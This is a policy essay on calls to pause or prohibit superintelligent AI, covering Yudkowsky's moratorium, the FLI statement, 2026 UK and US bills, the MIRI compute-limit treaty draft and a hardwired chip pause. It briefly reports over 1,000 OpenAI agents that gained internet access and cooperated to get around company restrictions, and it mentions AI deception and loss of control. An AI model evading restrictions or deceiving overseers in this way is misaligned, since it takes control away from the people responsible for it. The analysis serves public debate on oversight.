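
Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for some twenty years, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he called a six-month moratorium better than none, but wanted one that was "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the computation in any training run, an idea that later treaty proposals developed. He also wrote that member countries should be willing to bomb a large cluster built by a country outside the agreement.

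His main reason was the time needed to learn how to make superhuman AI safe. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and he thought the safety work could easily take half as long, or about thirty years. Engineers usually learn from failures, but he expected the first serious failure with superhuman AI to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky believed that people could in principle build superhuman AI and survive, so he might eventually have agreed to lift the halt, but he did not say what finding would justify doing so. His argument also differs from the precautionary principle, which applies to uncertain dangers. He regarded extinction as the obvious result of building superhuman AI under present conditions, so he was asking for ordinary prevention.

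The case for Yudkowsky's plan therefore depends heavily on sharing his confidence that catastrophe is likely. In a forum discussion of his article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader who put the chance of catastrophe below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane", because bombing another country's data centres could start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky explained that he had not proposed nuclear strikes, only that governments should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. His prediction remains untested because nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

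### What happened instead

No developer paused. The institute had suspected that companies would privately welcome a pause but were afraid to stop while their rivals continued, and it hoped a joint commitment would remove this pressure. The Guardian (2023) reports that Tegmark later blamed a "race to the bottom". The letter had described the race accurately but gave no company a reason to stop first.

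OpenAI was to some extent already doing what the letter asked. In April 2023, Altman said that it was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time" (The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*). In May 2024, eight months after a six-month pause would have ended, the company announced that it had recently begun to train its next frontier model. The pause might have affected Google more. Google said in May 2023 that it was training its Gemini model, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

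AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reported that Altman also predicted the end of the era of "giant, giant models". He was wrong about size, since developers went on to train models with many times the computation of GPT-4, but he correctly expected models to improve in other ways too, such as through training to reason through a problem before answering. GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

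In September 2023, Tegmark cited a forecast that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, would arrive in 2026. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 as the expected date even for a "weakly general" system. The expected date had therefore moved back by about two years over roughly three years.

The letter had more effect on public debate. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether to slow down. The US Senate held hearings, and the British government organised an international summit on AI safety for that November. In May, Altman and other leading figures who had not signed the letter signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Fortune, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*,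 2023) but did not mention a pause.

Some of this attention would have come anyway, because GPT-4 was new and millions of people were trying ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, complaining that there had been a lot of talk and many photo opportunities but no new laws.

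### Whether it was a ban

On the day the proposal became news, Fortune (2023) called it a six-month ban. That label poorly fits the reason for the proposal, since the letter's supporters were worried about an uncertain danger. They cited developers' warnings and research on possible harms. *Policymaking in the Pause* also cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of some 700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, though only about 17% of those invited had replied. This evidence makes the threat plausible but does not show that it begins with models just above GPT-4's level, which was simply the best model available at the time.

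The letter's scope was narrow, but it placed the burden of proof entirely on developers, who were to show that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. A footnote supports this with an OECD principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", a much weaker requirement. A model with a small, well-understood chance of causing harm might meet the OECD principle but not the letter's standard.

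The letter gave the search for evidence to developers and outside experts without obliging or paying anyone to do it. *Policymaking in the Pause* estimates that only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making AI safe. Six months of their work would have totalled about 50 person-years, which is not much for a problem the letter presented as a threat to civilisation.

The institute also recommended lesser measures, including independent audits and required risk assessments before developers get access to large amounts of computing power. It wanted governments to adopt these whether or not developers paused. It argued that a pause was also needed because governments are slow, which is reasonable, but it did not show that the risk assessments alone would have given too little protection.

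Calling the voluntary pause a "ban" was inaccurate because developers could have refused to join, and those that joined could have resumed when they judged the conditions were met. The greater danger was that they would resume too early.

The fallback is harder to classify because the letter describes it in one sentence that sets no threshold, names no responsible authority and does not say when it would end. A law that expired after six months would have been a moratorium. If it had instead lasted until developers proved their models safe beyond a reasonable doubt, it would have been a ban in effect, because they would have had to prove the safety of models they were not allowed to train. Critics were right to warn of this, although the letter did not require legislators to write the law that way.

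The institute's choice of precedents also gave readers some reason to expect a halt much longer than six months. In another footnote, it lists human cloning, changes to the human germline (DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research and eugenics as technologies on which society had "hit pause". Hardly anyone wants eugenics to resume, and of the four, only gain-of-function research had resumed after a formal pause.

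## The call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown safe

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last at least until most scientists agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and lifting the prohibition has "strong public buy-in". These conditions make the measure look more like a moratorium than a prohibition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium and counted more than 50,000 signatories. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, President Obama's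 national security adviser Susan Rice, and several religious leaders.

### Scientific consensus

The words "will be done" make the first condition stricter than it looks. Scientists might agree that someone could build a controllable superintelligence and still doubt that the companies racing to build one would take enough care. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, gives a reason for the stricter condition. He argues in the online magazine Persuasion that even if one brilliant scientist found a way to keep control, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it. But this condition also requires scientists to agree on how companies and governments will behave, and specialists in neural networks have no particular expertise in that.

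Nobody has the job of certifying the consensus. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, could serve this purpose, but its chair, Bengio, signed the statement, so developers might not accept it as neutral. A survey could be used instead, but somebody would have to choose whom to ask. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for companies that would profit from a favourable answer, though not all of them would give one. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

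A large majority of researchers can consider the risk small while the average estimate remains large. If 90% of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other 10% put it at 50%, the average estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, even though nine in ten is a broad consensus by most standards. An official would need to know what level of risk counts as safe as well as how many scientists must agree.

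Researchers could study weaker systems during the prohibition, which makes the first condition easier to work toward than it would be under a halt on all training. Bengio wants them to work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". But nobody could test the design on a superintelligence, because the statement makes no exception for a supervised trial. Scientists would have to rely on theory and experiments with weaker models, and some may never find that sufficient.

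The words "not lifted before" also set only a minimum, like the "at least 6 months" in the 2023 letter. No one would have to end the prohibition once both conditions were met.

### Public support

The institute published a US poll alongside the statement. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because some of the other 95% may have had no opinion, and others may have wanted a regulated race.

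A poll can measure public support, but the statement does not specify which public must agree or what percentage of it. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that developers had never asked humanity for permission and added, "We did". The institute's poll surveyed only Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity, while a superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger people everywhere. If each country voted separately, someone would have to decide whether one refusal was enough to keep the prohibition in place.

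Many of the 64% might support developing superintelligence once scientists agreed it would be safe, since that was the condition the pollsters gave them. The second condition, public support, matters only if the public still refuses after scientists agree. Whether the prohibition would then be precautionary depends on the public's reasons for refusing.

People might accept the scientists' estimate of the risk but consider even a small chance of extinction too high. That is a precautionary judgment, of the political kind that the European Commission separates from scientific evaluation. It also fits the argument that a harm is morally unacceptable if it falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

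People might also refuse consent to superintelligence for reasons unrelated to safety. The statement's introductory paragraph, which appears in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, lists economic obsolescence and loss of dignity as well as extinction. A translator who expects to lose her living to a perfectly controllable machine has a serious objection that no safety research will answer. If her objection keeps the prohibition in place, the prohibition rests on consent. Similarly, a surgeon needs the patient's agreement as well as evidence that the operation is reasonably safe. The patient may refuse on religious grounds, and hardly anyone would call the rule that protects this refusal precautionary.

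The second condition may still be good, but its supporters need a democratic argument for it as well as the precautionary principle. They should also expect it to lengthen the prohibition, as moral objections to whaling lengthened the halt on commercial catches.

### What supporters call it

Supporters disagree about what kind of measure this is. Stuart Russell, who had also signed the 2023 letter, commented in the announcement, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction. Drug law already imposes this kind of requirement and is not generally considered a ban on drugs. However, a drug company knows which authority will decide and what evidence is required. It also doesn't need to win public support, which the call makes a condition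 but Russell's description omits.

Other signatories' comments suggest a permanent ban. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence, by definition, "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If he is right, nobody can meet the first condition, because a controllable system would not be a superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called building such machines immoral as well as dangerous, and evidence of safety would address only the danger.

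Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister and member of the House of Lords, used several terms for one measure in his February 2026 article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. The title calls for a moratorium on research, the line below it calls for a pause on the most advanced models, and the text supports a prohibition on superintelligence "for the foreseeable future". These differ in scope as well as length. Taken literally, a moratorium on superintelligence research could stop people from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. Hunt also cites precedents that vary just as much. The Chemical Weapons Convention permanently outlaws a class of weapons, whereas the British standards for in vitro fertilisation allow clinics to operate.

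Miotti is more consistent. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME in September, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for pacing, meaning slower growth in capability so that safety work can keep up. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the British broadcaster LBC, that merely slowing down would do nothing about the danger of extinction. In Persuasion he justifies the prohibition by arguing that no technical solution is in sight. Research could in principle change that, so his reason is precautionary, even though he gives no condition for lifting the prohibition.

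Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, uses "moratorium" and "pause" for temporary measures and "ban" for a permanent one. In March 2026, he introduced the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would let construction resume once Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. In September, according to Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'*, he called for "a PAUSE on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence". The pause would end once a federal regulator had established safety rules.

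Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he said that the people of America and the world "must determine that future". This resembles the statement's second condition. Under a permanent ban, however, Americans who changed their minds would have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

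### The bills of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament. ControlAI had drafted the bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that it would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". It would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could go into developing such systems. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

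Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government refused. The next debate is due on 13 November, but bills from individual members seldom become law without government support.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, states that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent systems. A new federal department would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which presumably means dissolution.

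Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also forbid systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Precursors in the American bill are therefore capabilities, not inputs as in the British bill. According to the Los Angeles Times, the American bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

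### Defining something nobody has built

Critics' most forceful objection is that legislators cannot define what they want to forbid. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column on a conservative website, argues that "superintelligence" has no technical or legal definition. Supporters have offered several definitions, but these differ in important ways. The sponsors of the American bill gave two, one in their summary and one in the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

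| Source | A system is superintelligent if it |
|---|---|
| Hardin, for the institute | can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks |
| *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* | can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sanders and Casar, summary | matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily do so after modification |
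| Orlando Advocate, press release | exceeds human performance across most domains |
| Mondaq, on the British bill | can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or circumvent the authorities |

Both American versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

The difference between "matches" and "exceeds" could determine whether models already in use are legal. On the day Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If Astra is as capable as people at most intellectual tasks, it matches human performance across a broad range of them. The new department might then have to supervise its destruction under the summary's definition, but Astra might be legal under the press release's definition.

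Comparing AI with people also requires a list of tasks. Suppose a model beats the best humans at 480 of 1,000 tasks, or 48%. If an official adds 100 mathematical puzzles and the unchanged model beats the best humans at all of them, its share rises to 580 of 1,100, or about 53%. The model then outperforms all humans at most of the listed tasks.

The British definition avoids this problem by describing the harm, but it may cover the wrong systems. A program that could only disable emergency services could perhaps meet it. A far more capable system might fall outside it if its developer could show that the system always obeyed. The definition would then contain an exit condition that the prohibition itself lacks. But a court might still decide that an obedient system "can cause serious damage" in the wrong hands.

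Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training, so someone could commit the offence of developing a superintelligence before anyone knew the model was one. That is hard to reconcile with a penalty of 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

Supporters can reply that the law manages with broad definitions elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of Hunt's examples, covers any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, and also lists particular chemicals for inspectors to check. Legislators could combine a broad ban on superintelligence with a list of measurable warning signs. This reply only partly succeeds, because chemists usually know what they are making, while AI developers may not know what a training run will produce.

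### Banning a result and halting an activity

Governments that wanted to prevent superintelligence would have to stop developers some way short of it, because banning a result often requires limiting the activity that leads to it. Similarly, a town that wants to keep a dam from bursting has to limit the water level, and if nobody knows how strong the dam is, the limit has to leave a wide margin of safety.

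Each bill does this through its precursors. Inputs such as chips are fairly easy to count, but many are also used for ordinary AI. Capabilities are more closely tied to the danger, but the American list of them is broad. Read literally, "the ability to deceive humans" would cover a chatbot that can bluff at poker. A strict reading of the precursor rules could stop much of the work on general models, though developers could still make a model cheaper or train it for a single task. Townhall's column therefore goes too far when it argues that a ban would stop all improvement of models.

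Miotti says ControlAI's draft bill for Congress would let other AI development continue for defence and economic competitiveness. Casar also told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI. Both claims are more plausible for narrow tools, such as a program that predicts how proteins fold, than for the general models that companies sell today, because training that makes a model better at programming may also bring it closer to automating AI research.

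Miotti's case for enforcement, like the Future of Life Institute's in 2023, relies on the small number of chip suppliers and the visibility of large data centres. But he expects better algorithms and chips to make superintelligence possible with much smaller facilities, perhaps within a few years. Authorities would then have to keep lowering any limit on computing power, so the ban would restrict more and more activity even though its aim stayed the same.

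The 2023 letter would have halted an activity that inspectors could check, but there was little reason to think that danger began just above GPT-4. A ban on superintelligence targets the danger itself, but a violation may become apparent only when it is too late. Compute thresholds can help because developers can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed them. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes an earlier Senate bill that would apply to developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty to postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades.

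### The six questions

| Question | The 2025 statement | The ban in the American bill | The pause in the same bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Warnings of lost control and extinction, and objections to other changes | Similar warnings, and AI break-ins in 2026 | The same |
| Scope | Developing superintelligence, anywhere | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Developing the most advanced AI |
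| Exit condition | At least scientific consensus and public support | None | A working regulator with rules and a review process |
| Burden of proof | On those who want to build | No showing of safety is enough | On developers, who will need approval |
| Search for evidence | Assigned to nobody | Federal monitoring and scientific advice | The same |
| Lesser measure | None discussed | The approval system that follows the pause | Not discussed in the sponsors' summary |

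The call for a prohibition had a stronger trigger in September 2026 than a year earlier. Sanders's announcement cites more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that gained access to the internet and cooperated to get around the company's restrictions. This shows that a leading developer could lose control of a system weaker than superintelligence, though not that a superintelligence would cause extinction. It supports tighter controls on existing models at least as directly as a ban on future ones.

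The American bill would do more than the statement to find the missing evidence, because it would set up a board of independent scientists. Their advice could help end the pause, but the ban would remain even if they discovered a reliable way to control a superintelligence. By the test of form, the ban is a prohibition and the pause is a moratorium. The statement falls between them because it has an exit condition but names nobody to declare that developers have met it.

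The bill already provides for federal approval of advanced AI, a lesser measure than a ban. A regulator that can judge which systems are safe could refuse a dangerous superintelligence without a separate ban, and if it can't judge this, the approval system itself may be too weak. Supporters could answer that the ban protects against a regulator that yields to political pressure or misjudges a system that is good at deception. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who credits the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but prefers "a more measured approach".

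The critics' remaining objection is that a prohibition would forgo the benefits of superintelligence. Bengio himself thinks that advances in AI could solve major global problems, and someone with an incurable disease might die waiting for a treatment that only a superintelligence could discover. Aguirre and other signatories answer that controllable tools can provide the benefits people want. That may well be true of many benefits, but nobody knows how much progress in medicine would depend on superintelligence. The loss also depends on the conditions for lifting the prohibition. If scientists and the public were satisfied after ten years, the statement's prohibition would delay these benefits by about a decade, whereas a permanent ban would rule them out unless Congress repealed it.

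## Proposals for a worldwide halt with computing limits

A national ban would leave developers in other countries free to continue, so some supporters of a halt want a treaty. The most detailed text so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles put into treaty form the cap on training runs that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky demanded in 2023. The researchers offer the draft as one way to carry out the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute had called for in a statement a month earlier. They admit that governments lack the political will to adopt it, and they describe its figures as best guesses.

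### Permitted and forbidden training

The draft defines a superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers would have preferred to limit training by what the finished model could do, but nobody can reliably predict that, so the draft limits the computation used for training instead.

| Computation in the run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
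|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Forbidden |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Before a training run that needs approval, the developer's government would have to give the treaty's technical body an estimate of the computation and access to all the code and data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The developer could use only training techniques from an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

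People could keep using existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026), which analyses a regime based on the draft, justifies this by arguing that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers trained a model that was, inspectors would also have to monitor its use, even on small groups of chips, which might be prohibitively difficult. This is a serious argument for stopping early. It also means that permission to use existing models depends on how capable they are when the treaty takes effect. The MIRI researchers made their judgment in August 2025, before the AI break-ins of 2026.

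### What the upper limit would stop

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the upper limit. Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At the researchers' price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the company would have paid roughly $31 million for its chips. If it rented them at $2 an hour each, the run would cost about $1.4 million.

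Many more organisations can afford a training run at the MIRI limit than can afford a frontier run, including some universities and medium-sized companies. The researchers estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The 2023 letter would have paused only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, and President Biden's reporting rule began at a hundred times the MIRI limit.

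The limit would also allow more capable models over time. The researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match GPT-4 with a twentieth of its computation after about 2.7 years. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so by 2025 a run just under the limit might have produced a model about as good. But that model would have been much weaker than those already available, and few customers would have paid for it. In practice, the limit would stop companies from developing any new general-purpose models to sell.

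The researchers set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, partly because better algorithms could produce equally capable models with less computation. Toxicologists also build in a safety factor, but they start from animal studies. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a catastrophically dangerous model, so the safety margin could be tenfold or ten-thousandfold. This makes it very hard to judge whether the limit is proportionate.

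### Finding and watching the chips

Governments could enforce the limit only if they knew where the chips were. Within 120 days, each would have to find every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and place it in a declared facility. With faster, less precise arithmetic, sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but a forbidden run would be impractical. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely.

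Inspectors would track new chips from factory to data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally get no new AI chips, which is meant to encourage them to join.

To check what the chips were doing, the technical body could use inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use, or devices on the chips themselves. It could also require slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, slowly connected chips can still run models that answer users' questions, but cannot practically train a large model. If no method gave enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off. A shortage of good inspection tools could therefore turn a halt on training into a halt on use, and the researchers think that chips secure enough for remote monitoring are two to five years away.

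If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the other would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. The proposal partly makes up for this by having both countries independently verify compliance through their intelligence services, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

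Under the draft, a country that kept training superintelligence after sanctions had failed could face sabotage or military attack, as in Yudkowsky's 2023 article. The draft limits such attacks more carefully than he did, requiring that they be necessary and proportionate and that the attacker publicly state the conditions under which it will stop. None of the draft's fifteen articles states the conditions under which the halt itself would end.

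### Limits on research

If algorithms kept improving, a fixed limit on computation would gradually become less effective. With the computation needed for a given ability falling to a third each year, governments would have to lower the sixteen-chip limit to a single chip in about two and a half years to maintain the same protection. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which the researchers consider undesirable even if possible. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

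The draft therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of spreading a training run over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which is forbidden. Governments could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. To enforce this, officials could interview AI researchers, track where former researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, so enforcement may be feasible. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted if it did not make AI more capable in general.

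The draft's restriction on research is its closest provision to a prohibition. Developers can calculate a training run's computation in advance, but researchers often can't tell whether an idea will "significantly increase" a model's capabilities until they try it. The researchers who drafted it acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here as unavoidable. They cite as precedent American law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has treated certain information as restricted from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. They also note that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional.

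The research limits could also delay the evidence that would justify ending the halt. Much of that evidence would have to come from alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many alignment methods are training methods, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions better also tends to make it more useful. Researchers would keep considerable freedom, since they could study every existing model and train one further with up to 10²³ FLOP, or about three days' work for 1,000 H100s. But above 10²² FLOP they would first have to get a new method onto the approved list. The technical body would have to develop better ways of monitoring chips, but none of the fifteen articles requires anyone to do or fund alignment research. Funding for safety research is only recommended, in a separate list of preparations.

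### How the treaty could end

The draft treaty has unlimited duration. In the accompanying discussion, the researchers suggest conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions, including an alignment field with years of success, agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the four researchers, describes a halt that would last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades.

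These conditions would not bind anyone, because they are not in the treaty text. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but it would not have to decide whether to continue the halt. Only the Executive Council could amend the treaty, and other countries could recommend changes but not vote on them. Because the council would again decide by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place alone. Each would have even more power than the minority of governments that has kept the whaling moratorium in force.

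Leaving the agreement would not help a country resume training. It would have to give a year's notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and accept that others might still attack any attempt to build superintelligence.

The researchers answer the objection that the halt would be too long by saying that world leaders could end it early if a shorter one proved sufficient. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their answer would be stronger if no single government could block an early end. Both governments would have something to gain from resuming training once it was safe, whereas the countries that oppose all whaling never had anything to gain from resuming it. But the two governments' interests could still diverge. A country that was behind when the halt began might prefer a long one, because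 it would freeze or shrink its rival's lead.

### Ending the production of training chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would replace chips that can train frontier models with chips that can efficiently run models but not train them. The new chips would restrict some of the operations that training requires, and some could have an approved model built into their circuits. As governments phased out the old chips, the world would gradually lose the capacity to train.

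In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper column that Mint published in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause in AI development could last a decade or more. They rely on how few companies supply the industry. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it gets its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has.

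Fithian thinks nobody could hide a training run on the scale of Astra's while pretending to use the chips for something else. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train the model. Even if those chips were no faster than the H100s in the earlier example, four months of training would take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 400 times MIRI's upper limit. A pause that aims only to stop models beyond Astra would therefore be much easier to enforce than one that has to catch a company with 1,000 chips. It would also forbid less, at least until the old chips were gone.

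However, this advantage would shrink. If the computation needed for a given ability continued to fall to a third each year, then after five years a cheat could match Astra with about 400 chips running for the same number of months, and after ten years with two. The pause itself would probably slow this progress, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and companies would have less reason to pay for them. No one knows by how much, and the column acknowledges that the possible length of a pause depends on gains in training efficiency. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post about a paper on verification, suggests that any such policy may break down once the training runs it must prevent become too small for governments to police. On this view, the ten years are an estimate of how long the pause could hold, not of how long it would take to make AI safe.

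The hardwired pause would avoid most of the hardware overhang that Belrose feared, because there would be no stock of unused training chips. For the same reason, governments could not end it quickly. Manufacturers would need time to return to the old designs, and by then some companies might be earning a great deal from the few approved models. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. The companies would also have a strong reason to lobby against ending the pause.

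The column suggests that learning could continue during the pause through internationally governed "scientific preserves", which could keep some training chips for research that scientists declare in advance and carry out openly. If these preserves allowed large enough experiments, they could provide the supervised trial that the 2025 statement lacks.

### Calls without a fixed length

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The pause would have no fixed length. The group's proposal has covered models with more than 10¹² parameters, those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and those their developers expect to surpass GPT-4. The 10²⁵ FLOP limit is ten times MIRI's. PauseAI also wants an international agency to approve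 large training runs.

PauseAI openly accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. The pause could then be permanent, but its grounds would still be precautionary, since evidence of a solution would give the group a reason to lift it. Any moratorium with a safety-based condition could also become permanent, because the condition might never be met.

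In September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Read literally, this would stop companies from running their best models as well as training new ones, whereas both the MIRI draft and the hardwired pause would let them keep running existing models. Supporters may not intend to stop that, but the difference matters to anyone who uses such a model at work. On 30 September, the centre also published an opinion article, *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. The words "only path" imply that no lesser measure would be enough, which needs to be supported by a comparison with the alternatives.

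### Whether international law requires a halt

Supporters of a treaty would have an easier case if states already had a legal duty to stop dangerous AI development. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 article by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, argues for a duty of this kind. First, it treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, so states may not wait for certainty when the harm could be irreversible. Second, it relies on the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. The article concludes that the two together require states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction.

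The first step is open to dispute. In 2006, the WTO panel on GM crops declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was part of customary law. Five years later, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. But a trend is weaker than an established rule, and the case concerned seabed mining. The second step has a stronger basis in treaties. However, human rights law mainly governs how a state treats people under its own jurisdiction, and most of the people a superintelligence might kill would live elsewhere.

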